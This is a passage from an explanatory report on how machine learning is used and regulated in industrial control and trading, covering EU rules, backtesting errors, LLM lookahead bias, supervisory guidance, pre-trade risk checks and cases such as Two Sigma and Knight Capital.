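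The same machines would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU amended the act to avoid this overlap, so most of its requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply until specific standards for AI in machinery exist.

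Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this as a two-year limbo for people who work beside such machines. It gives the example of a forklift truck whose learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The criticism is partly right, because manufacturers have no binding rules yet on things like the quality of training data. But the amendment also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so moving machinery out of the act creates a gap only if the Commission misses its deadline. Meanwhile, the outside assessments and record-keeping begin in January 2027.

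The amended AI Act also changes what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, does not count, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A learned steam controller could be classed either way, because the new provisions don't specify whether to judge it alone or together with the shutdown system behind it. Its failure is dangerous without the shutdown system, but causes an accident once in hundreds of years with it.

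### What accident records can show

Public records make it hard to tell whether a learned controller has contributed to an industrial accident. A rule the US Chemical Safety Board adopted in 2020 requires companies to report releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial damage. Reports must include details such as the substance, the quantity and the number of casualties, but not the kind of controller running the process. The rule does not cover near misses that the shutdown system stopped in time.

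Most other records are not public. Under the Machinery Regulation, logs of safety decisions are available only to national authorities that give a reason for requesting them. CISA encourages companies to share information about AI security incidents voluntarily. ENEOS itself reports that its controller has caused no problems. By 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, but they will cover only high-risk systems.

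Even with complete accident reports, it would take many years to tell whether learned controllers cause more accidents than conventional ones. If 20 plants used learned controllers that each caused 0.005 accidents a year, they would have one accident between them every ten years on average, compared with one every 50 years with conventional controllers. Demands on the shutdown system are far more frequent. The same 20 plants would have about ten a year with learned controllers and two with conventional ones, so owners who pooled their shutdown logs could probably detect the difference within a year or two.

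## Where machine learning enters trading

A trading firm sees its profits and losses every day, whereas a plant owner may wait years for enough accidents to compare two controllers. Even so, a bad trading program can go unnoticed for months because of luck. Outsiders find it hard to establish which part of the trading a learned model does, because an investment usually passes through several programs before it reaches the market, and some of them contain only hand-written rules.

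Suppose a fund managing $200 million is considering buying shares that trade at about $50 (the figures in this example are invented). The table shows where the fund could use learned models between first considering the shares and buying them. Supervised learning, the most common method, trains a model on examples whose correct answers are known.

| Step | Learning methods | What the model can decide | What fixed rules decide |
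|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the price | Supervised learning; language models for text | The expected return | Which shares the fund may buy |
| Choose a position | Supervised learning; sometimes reinforcement learning | How much to hold | The largest holding and the total risk |
| Split the order | Supervised learning; sometimes reinforcement learning | The size and timing of each piece | The total quantity, the deadline and the worst acceptable price |
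| Choose a venue | Supervised or reinforcement learning | Where to send each piece | The list of approved venues |
| Quote prices as a market maker | Supervised or reinforcement learning | The buying and selling prices | The largest order and the largest holding |

### Forecasting the price

The fund's forecasting model learns from past examples. Each one pairs facts about a company on some date, such as its profits and recent price changes, with the return on its shares over the following month. If *X* stands for the facts and *Y* for the return, training looks for the function *f* that minimises the average of

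(*Y* − *f*(*X*))².

The best possible *f* would give the true average return of companies with those facts. Nobody knows that average, so the model approximates it from the examples. A model with many adjustable weights can also fit chance patterns in the examples, and it then predicts badly. Developers limit this by penalizing large weights, as in ridge regression, or by restricting the model in other ways.

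Even good models have only a small advantage. IESE Business School's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* describes a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues that compared a machine-learning model's forecasts of one-year share returns with those of professional analysts in 922,157 cases. The model did better 54.5 per cent of the time. Adding the analysts' forecasts as an input raised this to 54.8 per cent.

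Trading costs can erase a small predictive advantage. If a model predicted the direction of a price correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, and each trade gained or lost 1 per cent, the average gain before costs would be 0.09 per cent per trade. Costs of 0.1 per cent per trade would turn that into a loss, which is why funds put so much effort into the later steps.

### Choosing a position

A standard formula for the share of the fund to put into one company is

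*w* = *m* / (*a* × *v*),

where *m* is the forecast return above that of cash, *v* is the variance of the return and *a* expresses how much the fund dislikes risk. With a forecast of 0.4 per cent for the month, a variance of 0.0064 and *a* at 5, the formula gives 12.5 per cent. But the fund has a rule against putting more than 2 per cent into any company, so it buys 4 million dollars' worth, or 80,000 shares. It would buy the same number if the forecast were twice as high. The model's forecast affects the size of the holding only when it is below 0.064 per cent. For most of the shares this fund buys, the model picks the company and the rule sets the amount.

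Reinforcement learning can combine forecasting with choosing a position, and it doesn't need a formula for how returns behave. The designers still choose the score the program is trained to maximize and the information it receives, such as past returns and the current value of the portfolio.

Several funds are open about using machine learning. IESE Business School names AQR, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma as pioneers. In 2024 the American investment firm Bridgewater opened a fund with about 2 billion dollars in which machine learning is the main basis for decisions. But a fund that says machine learning selects its positions could mean that a model sets every holding, or that it supplies one of a hundred forecasts which a conventional program then combines. XTX, a British trading firm, has 25,000 graphics processors for its research, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted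 in the IESE report, but the number of processors doesn't show what its models are allowed to do.

### Splitting the order

If the fund ordered all 80,000 shares at once, it would use up the cheapest offers and drive the price up against itself. An execution algorithm divides the order into small pieces. Its usual target is the volume-weighted average price, which is the average over the day's trades with each trade counted according to its size:

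Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares.

To match this average, the algorithm has to buy in proportion to everyone else's trading, so it needs a forecast of when others will trade. *AI in Trading* (2026), a report by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, gives an example in which learned models forecast prices and volumes, while ordinary rules determine how the order is split and timed.

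Here is a day on which the volume forecast is wrong.

| Period | Forecast share of the day's volume | Actual share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 30% | 20% | $50.50 |
| Midday | 20% | 20% | $50.20 |
| Afternoon | 50% | 60% | $50.00 |

The fund follows the forecast and pays an average of $50.19 a share, against a market average of $50.14. The error costs 5 cents a share, or $4,000 in total. If the price had risen by 50 cents during the day instead of falling, the same error would have saved $4,000. A firm should therefore compare the forecast volumes with the actual ones, because the money gained or lost on a single day is weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

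Reinforcement learning lets the program choose the size of each piece based on how the price responded to the last one. The program's score depends on the total cost of the purchase. The fund still fixes the quantity and the deadline.

### Choosing where to trade

Shares in a large American company trade on many exchanges and private venues at once. A program called a smart order router picks one for each piece of the order. Suppose the fund wants 500 shares and can buy them immediately on an exchange at $50.02. A private venue might supply them at $50.01, but if it doesn't, the fund will have to go back to the exchange, where by then the price will on average be $50.03. With a 60 per cent chance of success at the private venue, the expected price is

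0.6 × 50.01 + 0.4 × 50.03 = $50.018,

so trying it is worthwhile. With a 40 per cent chance the expected price is $50.022, and the router should use the exchange. A learned model estimates the chance, and the choice changes at 50 per cent.

The saving is a fifth of a cent per share, or one dollar on the piece. FMSB notes that such decisions need not be complex, but that a router makes them at great scale and speed. If the model overestimates the chance of a fill at the private venue by a few percentage points, the firm loses a tiny amount thousands of times a day, and no single order looks wrong.

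Exchanges can use learned models too. Nasdaq offers an order that trades only at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and only after a short wait. The wait protects slower investors from traders who can see a price change coming a few thousandths of a second earlier. A longer wait protects better, but more of the orders go unfilled. Originally the wait was the same for every share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has since approved a version based on reinforcement learning, according to the industry site LiquidityFinder. Nasdaq's model resets the wait for each share every 30 seconds, using more than 140 measurements of the market, and the wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. The investor still chooses the share, the quantity and the price limit. Before the launch, Nasdaq said that in its own research this version filled about 20 per cent more orders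 than the fixed wait did.

This is an unusually clear case of a narrow task for a learned model, because the model can only choose waits that the exchange has already judged acceptable.

### Quoting prices as a market maker

The fund may well buy its shares from a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. A market maker first estimates what the share is worth, then shifts both prices to keep its own holding under control. A simple rule is

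centre of the two prices = estimated value − *k* × shares held.

Suppose the estimate is $50.01, the firm holds 20,000 shares it would like to sell, and *k* is 1 cent per 10,000 shares. The centre is then $49.99. With 3 cents on either side, the firm offers to buy at $49.96 and to sell at $50.02. On an ordinary sale it earns 1 cent a share. But if news has raised the true value to $50.05 and the firm hasn't updated its estimate, it loses 3 cents on every share it sells, and the fastest traders will rush to buy. Market makers therefore revise their estimates constantly.

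The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, examined four large firms of this general kind, called proprietary traders because they trade with their own money. The AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80 to 100 per cent of the firms' algorithms for heavily traded products, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. The models continuously predicted each product's value, and the algorithms changed or cancelled orders in response. This is strong evidence of routine use, although it dates from 2023 and covers only four firms. It is also consistent with a design in which the model estimates the value and a formula like the one above sets the prices.

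With reinforcement learning, a program can learn what prices to quote directly from the profits and losses that follow. It is much less clear which market makers do this. IESE Business School says Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu post and adjust their quotes by algorithm, but an algorithm can do that without machine learning.

### Three scenarios from the industry

The three case studies in FMSB's report are illustrative scenarios with unnamed firms, so they show what practitioners find plausible but are not records of systems in use.

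The most conventional example is a currency dealer. Language models turn news and central-bank documents into numerical measures of sentiment. These models are too slow to trade directly, so other models combine their output with market data to predict prices and the cost of trading. Reinforcement learning then helps the dealer time its orders and adjust the prices it quotes to clients. Conventional software checks everything against limits on price, size and total position before it reaches the market.

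In another scenario, two dealers in the bonds of medium-sized companies each use a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps learning from its own trades. The agents set prices and order sizes with little human input. FMSB says elsewhere in its report that no current trading system is fully autonomous, so this scenario seems closer to a warning than a description of present practice.

In the remaining scenario, a client asks for a price and a language model searches the firm's emails, call records and past trades for relevant information. It might find that the client has been trading less than agreed and recommend a worse price. Usually a salesperson reads the recommendation, but in some cases it goes straight to the pricing software. This seems inconsistent with FMSB's statement that firms are not understood to use generative AI in direct trading applications. Although the model doesn't send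 orders, it can change what a client pays without anyone reading its reasons.

FMSB says AI in trading is most often used in small parts of larger systems, mainly to supply forecasts. It bases this on discussions with its members, who know their own systems well but also have an interest in FMSB's conclusion that existing rules are broadly sufficient.

### How much trading uses machine learning

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin published by the European Central Bank, says that algorithmic trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of equity volume in the United States and other major markets. The bulletin credits the figure to the IESE report, and the views in it are the authors' own.

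It looks much like older estimates of all algorithmic trading. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates, which it dates to 2022, that put algorithmic trading at 60 to 73 per cent of equity volume in America, 40 to 50 per cent in Europe, and more than 70 per cent in futures. Other counts of automated trading are similar. RegAlert's *AFM Market Watch 8* (2023), a summary of a paper by the Dutch regulator, gives 74 per cent of transactions on Dutch markets, and Tearsheet's *AI becoming just another tool in the trader toolbox* gives about 75 per cent of market volume.

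If the bulletin and the 2022 estimates were both right, almost every algorithmic order in the United States would depend on machine learning, including those from programs that just follow a timetable. Europe would have more trading based on machine learning than it had algorithmic trading of any kind in 2022. The bulletin's figure most likely counts all algorithmic trading, and the words "based on machine learning" are probably a mistake. The similar ranges don't prove this, but the figure shouldn't serve as a measure of machine learning without better support.

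The true share of trading volume that relies on machine learning might still be high. Suppose algorithms handle 65 per cent of volume, of which market makers like the four Dutch firms account for 40 points and execution algorithms for 25. If 90 per cent of the market makers' trading relies on machine learning and a third of the execution algorithms use learned forecasts, the share is about 44 per cent (36 + 8). It falls to 36 per cent if execution algorithms are excluded because their models only supply a forecast and rules do the rest. These inputs are guesses, and nobody appears to have published measured ones.

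Counting trades is also difficult because every trade has two sides. If programs make 60 per cent of all purchases and sales, and buyers and sellers meet at random, then 84 per cent of trades involve a program on at least one side but only 36 per cent on both. People who quote a headline percentage rarely explain which of these measures they are using.

FMSB calls the use of AI in financial markets "relatively nascent", which seems to contradict the AFM's finding about the four firms, mostly because the two use different definitions. FMSB is describing "more advanced" AI, such as deep learning and reinforcement learning. It treats simple regressions as traditional statistics, and notes that some people wouldn't call basic machine learning AI. The AFM would therefore count a market maker whose prices all depend on a modest supervised model as a heavy user of machine learning, even though FMSB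 would barely consider it a user of advanced AI.

A newer survey, AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), supports this reading. It covers 323 firms that responded in the first half of 2025. About 53 per cent used AI or planned to within a year, including 26 of the 36 proprietary traders. Of those 26, 65 per cent used it to tune their trading algorithms and 62 per cent to predict prices. Among the firms that used machine learning, 80 per cent used supervised learning and 29 per cent used reinforcement learning, which works out to 13 firms.

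The survey counts a two-person investment adviser and a global market maker as one firm each, so its percentages don't measure shares of trading. The 53 per cent figure also covers uses ranging from price prediction to asking ChatGPT to summarise a report, and 94 per cent of the users relied on general-purpose models.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75 per cent of the firms they surveyed used AI, but these included banks and insurers, so the figure is not specific to trading. The firms described only 2 per cent of their uses as fully autonomous decision-making. In a 2025 report, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, listed algorithmic trading among the activities in which firms increasingly use AI to support decisions. None of these surveys measures how much of the market's volume depends on a learned model. To find that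 out, regulators would have to ask firms to mark each order with the kind of program that produced it.

### Language models trading real money

In most reported successes of language models in trading, the model did not actually trade. IESE Business School cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which ChatGPT read news headlines from 2021 to 2023 and recommended shares to buy or sell. A hypothetical portfolio built on its recommendations performed well. The language-model investors in Anand and colleagues' experiments also traded only in a simulation.

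Sheng and colleagues (2025), also cited in the IESE report, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 percentage points a year more than those that didn't, after adjustment for risk. The funds gained most from using it to analyse information about individual companies, research that a person or another program then acts on. Funds that adopt new tools early may also have better staff and more data, so the tools may not explain all of the difference.

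In October and November 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran a public trial in which six leading language models traded cryptocurrency futures without human approval, each with 10,000 dollars of real money. After about two and a half weeks, two models were ahead, the better by about 22 per cent, and the other four had lost between roughly 30 and 63 per cent. With only one short run per model, the ranking is mostly noise. If a trader with no skill had a one in three chance of finishing ahead, a group of six would include at least one winner 91 per cent of the time. The models are now a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

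In the AFM's 2025 survey, 78 per cent of professional firms had no plans to introduce AI agents within a year, and 89 per cent had no formal policy on their use.

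## Testing a trading model and controlling changes to it

A firm first tests a new trading model with a backtest, in which a program works through old prices day by day, gives the strategy the data that would have been available each day, and adds up the profits and losses of the resulting trades. A backtest can cover ten years of trading in a few minutes and puts no money at risk. But it is easy to do badly, and most of the mistakes make a strategy look better than it is.

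Developers usually summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio:

(average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of the return.

The standard deviation measures how much the return varies from one period to the next. A strategy that earns 20 per cent a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2. The American stock market has had a ratio of roughly 0.4 over the long run.

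### Errors that flatter a backtest

When a strategy is tested on past data, it may use information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a share trades at $50 for weeks and jumps to $55 on a Thursday. A five-day average centred on Tuesday includes Thursday's price, so it rises to $51 two days before the jump. A strategy that buys when this average rises will seem to predict the jump. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading with language models, lists centred averages among the common ways that future information leaks into a test.

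It also describes developers who shuffle the days before splitting them into training and test data, so a model trains on Wednesday and Friday and is then tested on Thursday. Testing only on companies that are in an index today has a similar effect, because it leaves out those that went bankrupt.

Many backtests also understate trading costs. If the strategy with a ratio of 2 replaces its holdings every day, at a cost of 0.05 per cent of the portfolio each time, its trading costs total 12.5 per cent over 250 trading days. The return above cash falls from 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.75.

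Old prices come from a market in which the strategy did not trade. By a common rule of thumb, an order moves the price by

daily volatility × √(order size / the day's volume).

For a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2 per cent, and an order for 9 per cent moves it by about 0.6 per cent. A strategy with an expected gain of 0.3 per cent per trade therefore makes money at the smaller size but loses money at the larger. A backtest on recorded prices leaves out this effect and shows the same percentage profit for both sizes.

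### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Even a backtest without these errors can mislead if the developer runs many and keeps the best. Suppose a team tries 100 unrelated strategies on five years of data, and none has any skill, so that every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The measured annual ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.447. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, approximate the best result to expect among *N* such strategies as

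*s* × [(1 − *c*) × *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *c* × *Z*(1 − 1/(*N*e))],

where *s* is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, *c* is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. *Z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of results fall. With *N* at 100, this gives

0.447 × (0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68) = 1.13.

The team's best strategy will therefore show a ratio of about 1.1 by luck alone, well above the stock market's, and will probably earn nothing in live trading.

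To correct for this, the developer compares the winner with the expected lucky result instead of with zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

Φ[(measured ratio − best ratio expected from luck) / standard error of the measured ratio],

where Φ converts a point on the bell curve into the share of results below it. If the winner's ratio is 1.5, the calculation is Φ[(1.5 − 1.13) / 0.447], or about 79 per cent. Developers commonly want at least 95.

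| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio of a winner that scored 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% |

The full formula also increases the standard error for strategies with rare, large losses, because five good years may not include such a loss. For a strategy that usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, with daily returns that have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the 79 per cent falls to 76.

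The correction fails if nobody knows *N*, the number of strategies tried. A developer who tried 100 strategies but reports 10 will calculate 96 per cent and pass, and nobody can detect the other 90 from the winning strategy's returns. Honest developers can undercount too, because people forget ideas they dropped after an hour, and a colleague may have searched the same data the year before. A firm can run every backtest on a server that logs each attempt automatically. Even then, someone has to judge how many of the attempts were different, because a thousand settings of one rule may amount to only a few dozen independent strategies.

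Harvey (2013) offers a related method for deciding how much to reduce a reported Sharpe ratio when the developer has run many tests. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, instead test the process of selecting a strategy. A developer might split the historical data into 16 blocks, pick the best strategy on eight of them and see how it ranks on the other eight, then repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the eight. The probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks. Their method also requires the results of every attempt, including the failures.

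### Language models that have read the outcome

A language model can bring information about future prices into a backtest even when the developer has kept those prices out of the strategy's data. A model trained on text up to the end of 2023 has processed many articles about how share prices moved in 2020, so in a backtest of 2020 it may reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak had just announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318 per cent during the day, but none of this was in the question.

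The researchers used the combined probability of "up" and "down" as a measure of memorisation. It fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data ended. They also had the model forecast returns from news headlines. Within the training period, forecasts were about a third more predictive when the memorisation measure was one standard deviation higher, but this effect disappeared in 2024. This is good evidence that memorisation contributed to the model's apparent skill, though it doesn't show how much skill would remain without it.

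Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small language models from scratch, each with a different yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. The models classified 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When each year's headlines were classified by the model with the previous year's cutoff, a portfolio that bought on good news and sold on bad had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model classified all the headlines, the ratio was 3.65. Memorisation thus raised the result by about 14 per cent, but commercial models are far larger and may memorise more. Neither figure forecasts live profits, because a portfolio that changes every day has high trading costs.

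*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop for five published trading agents run on GPT-4o. Their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower in six months of 2024, after the model's training data ended, than in six months of 2021, although the market rose by between 13 and 14 per cent in both periods. In another test, the researchers altered the news and prices they gave the agents, and 82 per cent of one agent's predictions stayed the same.

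These results do not fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that such agents are repeating history rather than trading. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so luck could explain a good part of the drop. The agents' designers may also have tuned them on earlier years, and choosing the versions that did best in those years would explain some of the drop too.

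The safest remedy is to test only on dates after the training data ends, but that leaves little data. With one year of data, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is 1, so even a ratio of 1.5 is not significant at the 95 per cent level. Each newer model also starts with a shorter test period. Hiding company names helps, although Gao and colleagues warn that the model can still recognise events from other details.

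Agents that write their own backtests can introduce further leaks. *FinCosmos* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find their own data, uses ordinary programs to check each backtest and fails any run that used information from after the permitted date. Earlier research had found that language models given this job flag clean backtests as rigged, which was a reason not to use one here.

### Before the first full-sized order

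Backtesting a strategy does not involve sending orders to an exchange. In a conformance test, the firm connects its program to the exchange's test system and checks that both handle orders, cancellations and rejections the same way. This can reveal that the program treats a rejected order as completed, but it does not show whether the strategy is sound. Stress tests then check how the program handles missing prices, bursts of messages and conditions from past market crashes.

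In paper trading, the model receives live data and the program records the orders it would have sent. After a month, the developer can run the backtest over the same month and compare the two lists of orders. If the backtest bought a share on Tuesday and the paper-trading run bought it on Wednesday, the backtest probably used a figure that reached the firm a day late. A month is long enough to find such errors but too short to show that the strategy is profitable. Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years before its average record would meet the 95 per cent standard.

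Trading with small amounts of real money shows what orders actually cost. If the cost varies from trade to trade with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, a thousand trades are enough to measure the average to within about 0.006 per cent. But small orders hardly move the price, so the firm should increase their size in steps and measure the cost again at each step.

In the European Union, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to take several of these steps. They must run conformance tests before deploying or materially updating a system, and keep the test environment separate from live trading. They must set limits in advance on a new algorithm's orders, positions, instruments and venues. They must repeat their stress tests every year, using twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A person designated by senior management must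 approve each deployment, and the firm must record what each material change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. These requirements are meant to protect the market, so a firm can meet them all with a strategy that loses money.

A material change is harder to define when a model retrains every night and the code stays the same. One option is to test the retraining procedure as a whole. The developer works through historical data month by month, retrains the model on the data available at each point, and simulates its trades for the following month. The firm can then approve the procedure and hold back any new version whose orders differ too much from those of the previous one. This doesn't work well for an agent that learns between orders. FMSB acknowledges that such autonomy would make it unclear how a firm should test the system under existing rules. FMSB also wants validators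 to be able to reproduce a model's outputs under the same conditions, which they can't do if a supplier has since changed the model.

### What bank supervisors now expect

Banks also receive guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. In the United States, the main document was a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two months earlier, FMSB had cited the letter in arguing that existing rules were broadly sufficient for AI.

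The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the principle of "effective challenge", under which a model's critics need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. It recommends testing models on data and periods that developers did not use to build them. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model sooner if it limits the model or monitors it more closely. The 2011 letter called for a review at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the frequency depend on the model.

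Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's reinforcement-learning model for setting prices but not a language model that reads the news for the same trading desk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for comments on AI.

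On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic systems, including those used in market activities. It suggests judging a system by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, notes that the framework creates no new requirements.

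Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its own principles in a statement called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of models ranked by risk, have them validated independently, restrict those that perform poorly and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole process.

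### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

This bank guidance does not apply to hedge funds, but one of them, Two Sigma, is the clearest public example of poor control over changes. In January 2025 the SEC, the American securities regulator, found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Many staff could alter stored settings that controlled how live models traded.

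Meanwhile one employee changed more than a dozen models without authorisation, which led Two Sigma to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some clients earned higher returns and others lower. The firm repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The settlement also covered a separate breach of the rule protecting whistleblowers.

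In September 2025 prosecutors charged the former employee, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley, the indictment alleges that after Two Sigma discovered the scheme, he made more changes to hide the earlier ones. These are allegations against Wu. The SEC's case concerned the firm's failure to fix a known weakness and supervise him.

The models changed after the firm had tested them, so backtests could not have prevented this. Checking each model's profits might not have revealed it either. Suppose two unrelated models each have a Sharpe ratio of 1. With equal amounts invested in each, the pair has a ratio of about 1.4, because their losses often fall on different days. If someone then changes a setting so that one model copies the other, each model still has a ratio of 1, but the pair's ratio falls to 1 because the fund is making the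 same bet twice.

A firm can guard against such changes by requiring a second person to approve every new setting and by letting only the release software write to live models. It can also compare the live settings with the approved ones every night and stop any model whose settings differ. The people who run that comparison must not be able to edit the approved settings.

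## Stopping a trading algorithm that goes wrong

A tested model running with approved settings can still receive bad data or face market conditions unlike any in its tests. Trading firms therefore check each order before sending it, much as a plant owner puts limits between a learned controller and a valve. The checks are ordinary software and work the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model produced the order.

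Suppose a firm's program trades a share priced at about $50, usually in orders of up to 2,000 shares, or $100,000 (the figures for this firm are invented).

### Price and size checks

A price collar rejects any order priced too far from a reference such as the last trade. If the last trade was at $50, a 5 per cent collar stops the program from bidding more than $52.50 or offering to sell for less than $47.50. The firm sets the width based on how much the share price normally moves. If the collar is too narrow, it will reject good orders on the most volatile days, when the firm may most need to reduce its holding. The collar also fails if the reference price is missing or wrong.

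Size checks cap the number of shares in each order and the order's value. If a firm's largest genuine order of the past year was $400,000, it might set the limit at $1 million. That limit would stop a $100,000 order mistakenly entered as $10 million, but not a $50,000 order entered as $500,000. It also would not stop a thousand orders of $100,000 each, totalling $100 million.

Rejecting a genuine order can be expensive. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on failings at Citigroup's London trading firm describes a client who in May 2018 wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase in time. They split it in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no price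 limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. ESMA wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the hard blocks together. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring a deliberate action from the trader to continue, such as retyping the order.

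### Limits on position and loss

A position limit applies to the combined total of a firm's orders, and it should include those that have not traded yet. If the firm holds $4 million of a share and has orders out to buy another $3 million, a check that counts only the holding will show the firm to be within a $5 million limit, even though it may end up with $7 million. The firm can base the limit on how much it can afford to lose. If that is $500,000, and the price could fall 10 per cent before the firm managed to sell, the limit is $5 million. When the program reaches the limit, the software should block only purchases, so that the firm can still sell to reduce its position.

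A loss limit stops the program when the day's loss reaches a set amount. Suppose the program breaks even on average and its daily result has a standard deviation of $100,000. If results follow a bell curve, bad luck alone will trigger a $300,000 limit on about one day in 370, and a $200,000 limit on about one day in 22. Real markets have more extreme days than the bell curve predicts, so false alarms at the $300,000 limit will be more common than one day in 370. Each false alarm stops the program from trading for the rest of the day.

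A loss limit can also miss a loss because the software values the holding at the latest market price, which the program's own orders may have moved. If the program's buying has pushed the share price from $50 to $51, the holding looks profitable until the firm tries to sell it.

### Limits on message rate, and alerts

Every new order, change or cancellation is a message to the exchange, and a firm can limit how many messages its program sends each second. If the program has never needed more than 200 a second, the firm might set the limit at 400. False alarms are most likely in a fast market, and a market maker that can't cancel its old quotes will go on trading at outdated prices, so the limit should let cancellations through. A related control switches a strategy off after it has repeated itself a set number of times, and a person must turn it back on. Neither control catches a single huge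 order or a program that loses money slowly.

Alerts leave the decision to staff, so they can't be so sensitive that they produce more alerts than staff can read. At two minutes each, 200 alerts take nearly seven hours. Filtering out the less important ones saves time but may hide the one that matters. Alerts also don't stop trading by themselves, so a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second will send 30,000 more while someone spends half a minute reading.

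### The kill switch

A kill switch cancels every order that has not yet traded and blocks new ones. Firms can set it to trigger automatically when losses reach a chosen limit, or leave the decision to a named person.

A kill switch blocks new orders but leaves existing positions open, because each completed trade is a contract with another party that the firm can't cancel on its own. To get rid of the shares, the firm would have to place new orders in the opposite direction, which the switch blocks and which might move the price against the firm anyway. The firm may also want to keep some of its positions. Suppose it has promised a client the return on $10 million of shares and has bought half of them when somebody presses the switch. If prices rise by 2 per cent before it can buy the rest, it loses $100,000. Selling the half it already holds would double its exposure to a rise.

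A false alarm can therefore do harm. After a genuine alarm, the firm still needs a separate way to send orders and people who can work out what positions it holds.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

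Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. If the function ran after that change, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

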